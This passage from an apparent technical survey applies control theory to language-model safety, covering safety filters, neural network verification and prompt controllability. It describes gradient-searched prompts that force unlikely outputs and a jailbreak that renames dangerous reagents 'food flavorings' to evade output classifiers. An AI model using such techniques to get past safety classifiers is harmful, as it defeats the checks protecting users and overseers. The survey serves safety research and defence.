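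In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) treat each turn of a conversation as one time step. They call the model's latest reply the state, but their law of motion also takes every earlier reply and prompt as input, so the latest reply is not a complete state by the definition used here. For example, "Yes, go ahead" could lead almost anywhere, depending on the question it answers. The full transcript is a complete state for the model's next reply, but the user's next message also depends on things outside it. Cheng and colleagues make the user the controller because they want to know which outputs a user can obtain, whereas in a safety analysis the user is usually the disturbance.

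The length of a step also determines what a filter can undo. A filter that acts once per turn can discard a whole reply before anyone reads it. A filter that acts on each token can't take back earlier tokens if the user sees them as the model generates them.

An *agent* is a language model whose output triggers actions, such as clicking a button or steering a vehicle. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, separate token time from physical time. The agent writes "steer left" token by token, and the vehicle moves only after the end-of-text token. When they train a value function, each token counts as an action, but the margin keeps its old value until the end token. They also apply the discount factor of 0.99 only at end tokens, because applying it at every token would roughly halve the weight of everything after a 70-token command.

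The text is no longer a complete state for an agent. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compares text generation with robots. In text generation, appending a token to a prefix completely determines the next prefix. But a robot with the same recorded history and the same command can end up in different places, depending on what its camera missed.

### When two prefixes look almost the same

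A growing cache is awkward for learning a value function, so Karnik and Bansal replace it with the hidden state of the last token at layer 20. They also assume greedy decoding, and write the law as

$$z_{t+1} = \tilde f(z_t).$$

Under greedy decoding, the prefix determines the next vector. The equation requires a stronger condition, that the current vector $z_t$ alone determines the next one. If $z_t$ is taken at layer 20 of a 32-layer model, the remaining 12 layers still use information from the other tokens' vectors, so $z_t$ may not determine even the next token. Karnik and Bansal call their model a "partially observable abstraction" for this kind of reason.

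The equation can fail because of *state aliasing*, where different situations look the same to the function that evaluates them. Suppose one parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child who weighs 12 kg, and another sends the same message with a weight of 42 kg. Both replies begin "The right dose". The next token is "is" whatever the weight, so the vectors for "dose" can be almost identical. After "is", the model has to produce a number, and it finds the weight by attending to the question. The replies now differ, and a dose that is right for the heavier child could poison the lighter one. A value function that receives only the vector for "dose" will still give both conversations nearly the same value.

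The example is invented, but measurements make it plausible. *TIDE* (2026) compared the hidden states of pairs of tokens placed in otherwise identical sentences, using a Llama model with about a billion weights. The hidden states stayed close through almost all the layers and separated only in the last few. Pairs of numbers separated least and were still close at the end.

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, prove a related result for long inputs. If information about position fades with distance, the final vectors of a sequence and of the same sequence with its last token repeated once more become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. A simple average shows why. The average of one 0 and 300 ones is 0.99668, and adding another 1 raises it to 0.99669. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models,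 neighbouring values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so both averages round to 0.9961. Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024, for the last digit of a long row of ones that ended in a zero. At about 300 digits, it began to answer "one".

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), however, prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely give different last-token vectors in a standard transformer. For two fixed prompts, the squared distance between their vectors is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the weights. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. Random initial weights therefore also give them different vectors with probability one,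 and Nikolaou and colleagues show that training by gradient descent preserves this. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same vector.

If every last-token vector identifies its prefix, the vector is a complete state, because one can recover the prefix from it, append the next token and compute the new vector. But the theorem shows only that the vectors of different prefixes differ, not by how much. If two vectors are 0.01 apart and their correct values are +1 and −1, a value function has to change at a rate of 200 per unit of distance to get both right. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, and Nikolaou and colleagues say that rounding to low precision can give different prefixes the same vector.

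Steering creates a further problem because a controller that adds a vector to $z_t$ generally produces one that is not the vector of any prefix. The generation that follows then depends on the cache as well as on this new vector.

One remedy is to call a vector safe only if every situation that could have produced it is safe. Pandya and colleagues mention this approach for agents, though they use a single estimate to keep the presentation simple. The approach is sound, but if the vectors for 12 kg and 42 kg can't be told apart, the model has to recommend the lower dose to both parents.

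### A tree without loops

Each generation step adds a token, so the text never returns to an earlier prefix. Each prefix also has only one predecessor, the same prefix without its last token. The prefixes that can follow a prompt therefore form a tree.

This changes what "for ever" can mean. The car can stand still, and in the graph with states A to D the controller can stay at C, but a tree has no state where the system can stay. The usual solution is to have the end-of-text token lead to a finished text, which then never changes. A text can then avoid failure for ever either by finishing acceptably or by growing without end.

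With a limit of $N$ tokens, every text finishes, so the infinite horizon is unnecessary and the deletion algorithm would need at most $N$ rounds. Without a limit, every prefix still has finitely many successors because the vocabulary is finite, so the finite-horizon sets shrink to exactly the kernel.

The difficulty is the number of possible replies. If just two tokens are plausible at each step, a 100-token reply has about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ possible versions. Trial-and-error learning that stores a separate value for each state in a table depends on visiting the same state many times, but almost every reply soon reaches a prefix that has never occurred. A learned value function has to generalize from similar prefixes, and it will generalize badly if its inputs omit differences that affect the value.

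The tree simplifies the analysis when a text fails by containing something forbidden. Later words can't remove it, so any text that fails partway through also fails at the end, and the backward reachable set for the final step is the same as the backward reachable tube. This no longer holds if later words can change the verdict, for example by showing that a threat is a line from a novel.

With a fixed context window, states can recur. If decoding is also greedy and there is no end token, generation must eventually loop, because a deterministic rule on a finite set of states must return to an earlier state and then repeat what followed it.

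### If the model may always stop

The end token leads to an objection that seems to make most of the theory unnecessary for text. The argument follows directly from the definition of the viability kernel. Suppose that

- the controller may end the text after any prefix;
- nothing changes once the text has ended;
- ending a text that has not failed is not itself a failure.

Take any prefix in the constraint set and end the text there. Every later state is the same acceptable text, so the prefix is viable. This works for every prefix that has not failed, and therefore

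$$\mathrm{Viab}(K) = K.$$

If ending the text leaves the margin unchanged, the safety value function equals the margin function. The safe action set contains the end token and every token that doesn't make the text fail immediately. A filter that checks only the next prefix is then least restrictive, and looking further ahead can't improve it, because generation can always stop safely before the text fails. The only remaining difficulty is recognizing failure.

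Marín and Chaudhary (2026) make a form of this argument in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, where they apply Aubin's viability kernel to the supervision of language-model agents. Their state consists of statistics about an agent's behaviour, such as how far its recent tool use has drifted from normal. Their controller can tighten the thresholds for blocking the agent's actions or shut the agent down. They prove that the kernel is not empty, because shutdown is always allowed and they count stopped states as safe. They call the theorem "deliberately weak" because it does not show that the agent can keep working.

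In their proof, the controller waits until the statistics reach the boundary of the safe region. These statistics move in jumps and could skip the boundary, but the conclusion still holds because the controller could also shut the agent down immediately. To show that the agent can keep running safely, they would need tightening to outpace the drift, much as the car's brakes have to be stronger than the slope. They leave testing this condition on real agents for later work.

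### When stopping is not enough

Each of the three assumptions can fail. The designer decides whether the controller can end the text at any point. Karnik and Bansal's steering method adds a vector of limited length to the hidden state, which may not be enough to produce the end token. They also suggest halting generation when the value function predicts harm, which would restore the assumption.

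An acceptable prefix can make a harmful finished text. Suppose a reply says "Take two tablets", which is acceptable only if it goes on to warn against alcohol, and the warning takes six tokens. If the operator's length limit leaves at least six, the model can still finish safely. With five left, failure is unavoidable, although no rule has yet been broken. If $w$ is the number of tokens the warning needs and $r$ the number remaining, such a prefix is viable only if

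$$r \ge w.$$

This plays the same role as the car's stopping distance. It depends on judging only finished texts. If the reader sees each word as it appears, a strict rule would count "Take two tablets" as a failure at once. The stopping argument would then apply again, and the model would have to put the warning first.

Refusing to act can also cause harm. Pandya and colleagues give the example of an agent driving towards an obstacle at high speed that declines to steer. In one of their simulations, a guardrail that could only stop the agent had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping also ended the simulation before the crash. In a conversation, silence can be a failure if someone needs to know how to treat a burn. An empty final reply then belongs in the failure set, so ending the text immediately is not safe.

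The world may also keep changing after the agent stops. In an example from Pandya and colleagues, a shopping agent has to bring a cart under \$50 before checkout and can remove at most five items. If the cart contains nine items at \$12 each, removing five leaves \$48. If it contains ten, the lowest total the agent can reach is \$60, so the purchase will exceed the budget whatever the agent does. The checkout still goes ahead if the agent stops generating text. The kernel is therefore smaller than the constraint set here, for the same reason as with the car.

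### Finishing the task safely

A model that always stops is useless, even where stopping is harmless. A *reach-avoid problem* therefore adds a target, and solving it means finding the states from which the controller can reach the target without failing on the way. Without a disturbance, these states form the target's capture basin. For text, the target could be all finished replies that answer the question and do no harm.

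Let $g(x)$ be non-negative in the target and negative elsewhere. The reach-avoid value $W$ then satisfies

$$W(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max\big\{g(x),\ \max_u \min_d W\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\big\}\Big\}.$$

For $W$ to be non-negative, the present state must not have failed. It must also either be in the target already, or have an action that leads to another state with a non-negative value whatever the disturbance does. The computation starts from the target and adds states, whereas the algorithm for the kernel starts from the constraint set and deletes them. (Starting from the target matters, because otherwise a controller could postpone the task for ever.)

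If a reply must also complete its task, being able to stop safely no longer makes every prefix acceptable. Suppose a reply has used 480 of its 500 tokens on an introduction and still needs 50 for the answer. It can end harmlessly, but it can't complete the task. Nguyen and colleagues call an action that leads to such a state a "safe dead end". In a simulated search for an apple, one of the methods they compare ended early and caused little damage, but never found the apple.

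Their definition differs from the reach-avoid set in one important way. They keep the robot's policy fixed and ask how likely it is to finish safely after each possible action. If all safe completions count equally, the ideal rule multiplies the policy's probability for an action by that chance:

| Action | Policy's probability | Chance of safe completion | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
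| A | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 62.5% |
| C | 10% | 90% | 37.5% |

A, the policy's most likely choice, is ruled out because it leads to a dead end. The products for B and C, 0.15 and 0.09, are rescaled to add up to 100%. However, A is a dead end only for this policy. Another controller might still finish the task from there, in which case the reach-avoid set would include the state that A leads to. The rule also gives B a higher probability than C, although C is more likely to end safely, because the rule stays close to the policy's original probabilities.

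This again makes it necessary to look ahead, partly to keep the model useful, as in the reply with the long introduction, and not only to prevent harm, as in the shopping example. A method that improves the result for that reply has therefore not necessarily made the model safer.

### The proposal by Bajcsy and Fisac

Bajcsy and Fisac make the most developed argument for applying this theory to chatbots, starting from the fact that the world keeps changing. In their view, control engineers can analyze feedback loops rigorously but rely on hand-built state variables and crude models of people, while AI researchers have general representations of language and increasingly good simulations of human behaviour but no mature way of working out where the loop between a model and its users will lead. They also argue that a system that detects dangerous inputs still needs a method for finding a safe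 response.

They model the interaction as a game whose full state has three parts: the world, the AI's internal state and the person's internal state. The AI has access only to its own, $z$, which for a chatbot could be a language model's encoding of the conversation so far. Failure therefore has to be defined on $z$ as well. The *inferred failure set* $\mathcal{F}_{AI}$ contains the internal states in which, by the AI's assessment, someone may have been harmed. The safe set is

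$$\Omega^* = \{z_0 : \exists\,\pi_{AI}\ \forall\,\pi_H\ \forall\,t \ge 0:\ z_t \notin \mathcal{F}_{AI}\}.$$

This is the worst-case kernel with the person as the disturbance. The person's policy $\pi_H$ may use only actions that the designers consider possible in the situation. The widest set of actions includes everything a person could do, while a narrower one might rule out people hurting themselves when they understand the danger. If the set is too narrow, the guarantee doesn't cover some real users, but if it is too wide, some disastrous act could follow almost any useful sentence, so the AI can say very little.

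Once the state includes the person, a chatbot can't always avoid failure by stopping mid-conversation. If it has already told the child to put the bowl in the microwave, going silent doesn't remove the bowl. Never starting the conversation would still avoid failure, and Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that if this were the only aim, "we could simply not turn it on".

Bajcsy and Fisac propose a safety filter with the usual three parts. They prove that if its fallback works from the starting state and its monitor is accurate, the system stays out of the inferred failure set for any allowed human behaviour. Their 2024 paper is a roadmap, and they later trained filters of this type for simulated agents with Pandya and other colleagues.

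The equation they propose for computing the value function does not quite match the definition of the safe set. It takes the worst case over the person's actions, but the average over what the AI observes next. Suppose an instruction has a 90% chance of leading to a state with a value of 3 and a 10% chance of leading to one with a value of −1. The average is 2.6, so the filter would allow the instruction, even though failure can't be ruled out from the second state. To match the definition, the equation would need to take the minimum over every observation that could occur. Pandya and colleagues' equation also uses an average.

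The theorem also ensures safety only to the extent that the AI's internal state captures the relevant facts. If the chatbot's encoding of the conversation doesn't include the possibility that the bowl is metal, the system can stay outside $\mathcal{F}_{AI}$ even if the microwave catches fire.

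## Which outputs a neural network can be made to produce

A neural network in a controlled system can be the controller, a filter's monitor or the language model that writes the text. In each case, a guarantee for the system requires some limit on what the network can output. For a single network, researchers more often work forwards from inputs than back from failures. They start with a set of possible inputs and compute the set of outputs those inputs can produce. This output set can show that no input in the starting set leads to a bad output, but it can't show whether a good controller could avoid failure.

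### Pushing a set of inputs through the layers

Many networks alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. A very small network of this kind is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

It computes the absolute value of $x$, so inputs from −1 to 1 give outputs from 0 to 1.

The simplest verification method computes an interval for each neuron. Suppose a network outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$. Since $-x$ is also in $[-1, 1]$, each ReLU lies in $[0, 1]$, and adding the two intervals gives $[0, 2]$. An output of 2 is impossible because $x$ would have to be 1 and −1 at once, but the method ignores the fact that both neurons receive the same $x$. The result is sound because it contains every possible output, but if outputs above 1.5 counted as failures, the method could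 not rule them out.

*Linear relaxation* keeps the connection to $x$ by bounding each neuron with straight lines. For $z$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$,

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

In the example, the upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$. Their sum is 1, the true maximum, because $x$ cancels. The lower lines also cancel if both neurons use the same slope $\alpha$, which gives the true minimum of 0. With slopes of 1 and 0, the lower bound would be $x$, which can be as low as −1, so good tools search for the best slopes.

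A *zonotope* describes a set as a centre plus multiples of fixed vectors, with each multiplier varying between −1 and 1. Two neurons that depend on the same input share a multiplier, so cancellation works here too. But a zonotope encloses each ReLU between two parallel lines, which can be looser than using lines with different slopes. A *star set* also allows linear constraints on the multipliers, so it can describe less symmetric shapes, but finding its bounds requires solving linear programs.

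The last remedy is *splitting*. If we treat $x \le 0$ and $x \ge 0$ separately, one of the two neurons is always zero and plain intervals give the exact answer. The differences show up better on a lopsided range of inputs:

| Method | $x$ from −1 to 1 | $x$ from −1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 |
| Intervals | 0 to 2 | 0 to 4 |
| Zonotope | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 3 |
| Star set, or linear bounds with the best slopes | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 |
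| Intervals, split at zero | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 |

Splitting can make the answer exact for any ReLU network, since the network is linear once we fix which neurons are on. But 50 neurons that could be on or off have up to $2^{50}$ combinations, about $10^{15}$. Practical tools use *branch and bound*, which starts with quick-to-compute bounds and splits only the cases those bounds leave undecided.

### Why exact answers are expensive

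Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) recall in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. A linear program can easily check a proposed on/off pattern of the neurons, but finding the right pattern can be as hard as any problem whose answers are easy to check.

One such problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". A network can encode this clause with the neuron

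$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - a - b - (1 - c)\big).$$

With 1 for true and 0 for false, each clause's neuron outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Let $y_1$ be 1 minus the sum of these outputs over all clauses. Then $y_1 \ge 1$ exactly when every clause holds.

The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, however, and setting them all to 0.5 satisfies every clause numerically, because three halves add up to more than 1. A second output closes this loophole:

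$$y_2 = \sum_i \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)\big).$$

The output $y_2$ is zero if every input is 0 or 1, and positive otherwise. Deciding whether the network can produce $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$ together therefore solves the original satisfiability problem. With 100 variables and 500 clauses, the network needs only 700 hidden neurons.

The organizers of the annual verification competition use random formulas encoded in much this way to catch bugs in verifiers, because they know the right answers in advance. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and trained networks are often easier to verify than these encoded formulas.

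### When the network steers something

A controller's output changes the state, and the new state is the controller's next input, so any overestimate in the computed set of states carries into the next step. Suppose a network outputs $u = x/2$ and the state changes by $x(t+1) = x(t) - u(t)$. The state halves at every step, so a state that starts in $[-1, 1]$ is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. But if we compute an interval for $u$ and ignore its dependence on $x$, then $x$ in $[-1, 1]$ and $u$ in $[-0.5, 0.5]$ give $[-1.5, 1.5]$ for the next state, and the computed interval grows to about $[-58, 58]$ after ten steps.

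Tools for such loops are therefore designed to track how the controller's output depends on the state. One of them, CROWN-Reach, combines linear bounds on the network with *Taylor models* of the physical system, which are polynomials plus an interval that bounds the remaining error.

Sasaki and colleagues compare four tools on 12 control problems. The controllers have at most 12 inputs, five hidden layers and 1,000 neurons. On the adaptive cruise control problem, all four tools take about three seconds or less to prove that a car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front slows down.

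Other problems of similar size are much harder. In simulations of a docking spacecraft, the controller looks stable, but the set computed by CORA, a tool from Munich, "explodes over time", so it proves nothing. JuliaReach can verify this case only after the range of starting velocities is halved. For a quadrotor drone, CORA needs 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach splits the starting set into 1,024 pieces and takes almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeds only with a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six variables.

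Training can make a controller easier to verify. For a robot that must avoid an obstacle, CORA takes 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

The answer can also depend on details of the model. Three tools prove that a pendulum controller meets its specification when it updates every 0.05 s. The fourth, immrax, models the controller as updating continuously and finds that it does not meet the specification.

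### What the verifiers can handle

The competition for networks outside a control loop covers larger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

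The networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, for an image classifier called VGGNet-16. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 50 times larger than that. Size is a poor guide to difficulty, though, because some of the problems for VGGNet-16 let only a single pixel vary. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, can fail on much smaller image classifiers, even ones trained to be verifiable. On six such networks, it ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each.

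One benchmark for learned barrier functions tests whether a neural safety certificate excludes every failed state and whether the system stays inside the certified set, across an entire bounded state space. The certificates come from control tasks with two to six state variables, and their networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. So tools can check a learned safe set properly, at least when the system has few state variables.

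Verifiers can be wrong. The competition's winner gave one incorrect or unsupported answer, NeuralSAT gave 94, and an early prototype gave 955. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check, but the competition doesn't yet require such proofs.

Transformers are harder to analyze than ReLU networks of the same size. Attention multiplies vectors that both depend on the input, then applies exponentials and divides, so linear functions approximate it poorly. The competition's benchmark for vision transformers has two models, one with two layers and one with three, each with about 70,000 parameters. Its designers deliberately made them small and replaced one standard component with one that is easier to analyze. The inputs are small images in which each colour value may change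 by up to 1/255 of its range. Verifying these models is far from proving anything about a chatbot with dozens of layers that generates hundreds of tokens, each of which becomes part of the next input.

### Pixels can move a little, but words can't

Moving a token's vector slightly usually gives a vector that belongs to no token, whereas changing every pixel of an image by 1/255 gives another image that looks the same. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) stress in *Taming AI Bots* that tokens "cannot move continuously" and that mixtures of tokens are generally not valid tokens.

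A small box around a sentence's vectors is a poor way to represent the sentence's possible rewordings. It contains points that nobody can type, so a verifier may report a failure that can't happen. It also misses harmless rewordings, which may share few words with the original or have a different length. Replacing half the words with synonyms may preserve the meaning, while inserting "not" reverses it and moves every later token by one position. A numerical box does suit rounding errors, or a controller that adds a short vector to a hidden state, because those changes are numerical.

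The safeNLP benchmark builds its boxes from actual rewordings of sentences. The sentences come from two datasets, one of people asking whether they are talking to a robot and one of medical queries. Some variants change characters or words, and others are whole sentences rephrased by a language model. Another model, Sentence-BERT, turns each variant into a vector, which is then reduced to 30 numbers. The verifier must show that a small classifier, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, gives the right label to every point in the smallest box around a sentence's variants.

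This describes changes in wording better, but the proof covers only the steps after Sentence-BERT has converted the sentence to a vector. The vector of a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The box may also contain the vector of a sentence with a different meaning, for which the label proved for the box would be wrong.

### The prompt as a control input

If the inputs are texts, one can ask which outputs some prompt can produce. Two papers from 2023 formulate this question in terms of control theory.

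Soatto and colleagues take the last $C$ tokens as the state and let the user and the model take turns adding to it. With random sampling, almost any text is reachable with some tiny probability, so they keep only texts whose probability is at least $\theta$. They also consider only *meaningful* sentences, which they define as those one could assemble from passages found on the internet. A *meaning* is a class of sentences that a given classifier treats as equivalent. They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input makes the model produce it almost surely within a limited number of steps.

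Controlling the last few tokens has a necessary condition and a sufficient condition, both proved for a simplified conversation in which each turn is one token long. The necessary condition is that, with the most recent tokens fixed, the earlier ones can still produce every possible next token. The much stronger sufficient condition is that, with all other tokens fixed, changing a single token produces each possible next token exactly once. Even one pair of interchangeable words violates this condition. If replacing "big" with "large" leaves the next token unchanged, some other token can't be produced.

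Soatto and colleagues conclude that a well-trained chatbot is controllable, so a skilled adversary could steer it anywhere, although its designers could block some outputs during sampling. The conclusion relies on a postulate that the model's map from one state to the next is effectively one-to-one. That postulate is about meanings, where "big" and "large" may count as the same, but the theorem is about tokens. The paper works better as an early proposal for definitions than as a proof about real chatbots.

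Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, object to the restriction to meaningful sentences, since real users can type gibberish. They fix a text $x_0$, put a prompt of at most $k$ tokens in front of it, and use greedy decoding. The *reachable output set* $R^k(x_0)$ contains every output that some such prompt produces. A model is *k-ε controllable* on a dataset of texts and desired outputs if

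$$\Pr\{y \notin R^k(x_0)\} \le \varepsilon.$$

The definition needs a dataset because short prompts cannot produce every possible reply. Under greedy decoding, each prompt gives one output, and there are far fewer prompts of up to ten tokens than eleven-token replies.

They tested three language models of the time, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, on Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens, trying to control only the next token. They used a greedy search for prompts of up to three tokens. For longer prompts, they used an algorithm that chooses which tokens to swap based on the model's gradients.

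| Desired next token | Success with at most 10 prompt tokens |
|---|---|
| The one in the original article | Over 97%, all three models |
| One of the model's 75 most likely | At least 85%, all three models |
| Drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking | 46%, Falcon-7b |

Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer. Among the targets the search could reach, a token's original rank was a poor predictor of how long a prompt it needed. A token that is unlikely under ordinary prompts may therefore still become likely under a prompt chosen to produce it.

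A success in these experiments proves that the output is reachable. A failure shows only that the search didn't find a prompt, so the 46% is a lower bound. Ruling an output out takes a theorem, and Bhargava and colleagues prove one for a single attention layer. At a given position, let $P$ be the part of the output from $x_0$ alone that is perpendicular to the desired output. The prompt has to cancel this part. If the tokens of $x_0$ have total attention weight $g$ before normalization, and each prompt token has a weight of at most $e^{\alpha}$ and contributes a vector no longer than $L$, then cancellation requires

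$$g\,\|P\| \le k\,e^{\alpha} L.$$

If the inequality fails, no prompt of $k$ tokens can produce the desired output. The numbers $\alpha$ and $L$ come from the layer's weight matrices and from limits on the lengths of the input vectors. The exponential can make the bound very loose, since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. The theorem also does not apply to a whole model with many layers.

### Estimating reachable outputs from samples

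Cheng and colleagues treat the whole model as a black box, which lets them study entire replies and conversations. They choose a measurement of the reply, such as its length or a formality score between 0 and 1. The measurement must be bounded so that they can divide its range into a finite number $N$ of bins. They also choose a probability distribution over prompts, run many conversations, and record which bins the measurements fall into.

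Their first theorem gives the number of samples for one starting text:

$$m \ge \max\Big(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\Big).$$

With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the samples then hit every bin whose probability is $p$ or more. The reasoning is the same as for testing a learned value function with random runs, except that the samples could miss any of up to $N$ bins.

With ten bins, $p = 0.05$ and 95% confidence, 104 conversations are enough. With two bins, safe and unsafe, a threshold of one in a thousand takes 3,688 conversations, and one in a million takes about 3.7 million.

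A second theorem covers different starting texts. Cheng and colleagues call a bin *α-controllable* if at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of starting texts can reach it. To estimate these bins, they sample $k$ starting texts, estimate a reachable set for each, and keep the bins that appear in all of them. The theorem limits the share of wrongly included bins to $\epsilon$, at a chosen confidence, if

$$k \ge \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)},$$

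where $\delta_C$ is the part of the error probability allotted to choosing starting texts. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and both other numbers at 0.05, that means 57 starting texts.

In the main experiment, the user asks for a story with a certain formality, then gives templated feedback for several turns on whether the last attempt was too formal or too informal. Cheng and colleagues ran 204 conversations from each of 61 opening texts, with three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Without examples in the first prompt, no model covered the whole range of formality within five turns. Amo Alonso and Pavone note that Gemma3-4B covered barely half. With five examples, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B covered all of it and SmolLM3-3B covered 57%. The models often overshot, even though the feedback included both the requested score and the last story's score.

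Larger models in the Qwen3 family covered more of the formality range. Without examples, even the 14-billion-parameter version missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for choosing at random. Covering the range doesn't show that a model follows requests, because with random sampling, a model that ignored the request and wrote at a random level of formality would also cover the whole range.

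Results also varied by task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers and strings of a given length. Image generators did worse. The best one was typically off by 3.5 objects when asked for up to 20, and none gave control over colour saturation.

### What sampling can rule out

An output that appears in the samples is reachable, but one that never appears may be reachable too. The theorem of Cheng and colleagues shows only that such an unseen output has probability below $p$ under the chosen prompts, although they describe it as unreachable with confidence $1-\delta$. If 3,688 test conversations contain nothing unsafe, a service with a million similar conversations a day could still produce nearly a thousand unsafe ones daily.

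An attacker's prompts are not similar to the sampled ones. With Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens there are about $10^{48}$ prompts of ten tokens, so random sampling would practically never hit the one that a gradient search finds. Cheng and colleagues say that the guarantee does not transfer to another distribution of prompts. In the formality task the sampled distribution is narrow, because the prompts follow a template in which only one number in the user's first request varies. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some input does reach the requested levels of formality, including the extremes, so "not controllable" means not controllable with the prompts from this template.

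The intersection over starting texts can also exclude bins that should count as controllable. Suppose that 95% of starting texts can reach a bin and the other 5% can't reach it at all. The bin should count as 0.1-controllable, but it remains after 61 intersections only about 4% of the time. This contradicts Cheng and colleagues' statement that their estimate always contains the true α-controllable set. A missing bin is evidence that *some* starting text can't reach it with probability $p$, so the model is not fully controllable in that sense, but it isn't evidence that the output is unreachable from every starting text. Whether any starting text can reach the output matters more for safety, since an attacker needs only one that works.

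Measuring more properties at once quickly increases the number of samples needed. Six properties with ten bins each produce up to a million combined bins, and the theorem requires at least as many samples as bins. Many combinations may never occur, which eases the problem somewhat. Cheng and colleagues suggest using just two bins, safe and unsafe, so that the number of samples is no longer a problem. The result then depends on how replies are sorted into the two bins. In the formality experiments, another neural network did the sorting. If such a network scores a polite threat as safe, running more conversations won't correct the error.

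## Defining the forbidden region for text

A tape measure can settle whether the car has hit the wall. For text, somebody has to decide which states count as harm, then find a margin function whose sign agrees with that decision. The margin usually comes from one of four sources:

| Source of the margin | What the number means | Where it errs |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that receives the text so far | How far the estimated harm is below a threshold | Misses disguised harm and flags harmless text that resembles it |
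| A classifier on hidden states (a *probe*) | The same, or a distance from a learned boundary | The same, and often worse on inputs unlike its training data |
| A human label on the finished response | Safe or unsafe, with nothing in between | Arrives after the last token and doesn't locate the harm |
| A measured consequence, such as money lost | Dollars left before a limit | Arrives late and omits any harm that nobody measures |

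A classifier's score $s$ rises with harm, so the margin is a threshold minus the score:

$$\ell(x) = \tau - s(x).$$

A prefix that scores 0.3 has a margin of 0.2 if the threshold $\tau$ is 0.5, but it is in the failure set if $\tau$ is 0.25. Choosing $\tau$ therefore partly defines harm. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) choose $\tau$ for Google's detectors of hacking requests by minimizing a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

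Margins based on measured consequences have the clearest units. For the shopping agent with a \$50 budget, the margin is 50 minus the total in the cart, so −10 means the cart is \$10 over budget. But the agent could send the user's address to a stranger without changing this margin. The bank balance doesn't define harm either, because a \$500 payment may be theft or rent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that evaluate an agent's actions as well as its final reply. Its examples of destructive actions include data loss and "unauthorized transactions", though someone still has to decide what the user authorized.

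### The same words in different conversations

"You don't have to keep going" is sensible advice for a runner with a sprained ankle but a dangerous reply to someone who has just written about suicide. *AERIC* (2026) tests classifiers on this kind of harm, which can't be identified from a single phrase. It measures the probability that a classifier scores a harmful response higher than a harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5. On a set of conversations where context often determines whether a response is harmful, *AERIC*'s own probe reached about 0.72. ShieldGemma, a text classifier with 9 billion parameters, got 0.49.

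Innocent words can also carry harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on Anthropic's Claude models in which the user has the model refer to dangerous reagents as "food flavorings". A classifier that receives only the reply gets something like a recipe. With a classifier that also receives the request, testers found about 0.009 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, down from 0.019, though these rates come from only 2 and 13 cases. The failure set therefore has to be a set of whole prefixes, including the prompt.

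Sometimes even the prefix isn't enough to classify a request. In describing the safeguards on its Fable 5 model, Anthropic points out that scanning code for vulnerabilities can be routine defence or the first step of an attack. If a defender and an attacker type the same request, no function of the prefix can label both correctly. The designer has to block the defender, let the attacker through, or add information about the user to the state.

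### A response that turns offensive at token eight

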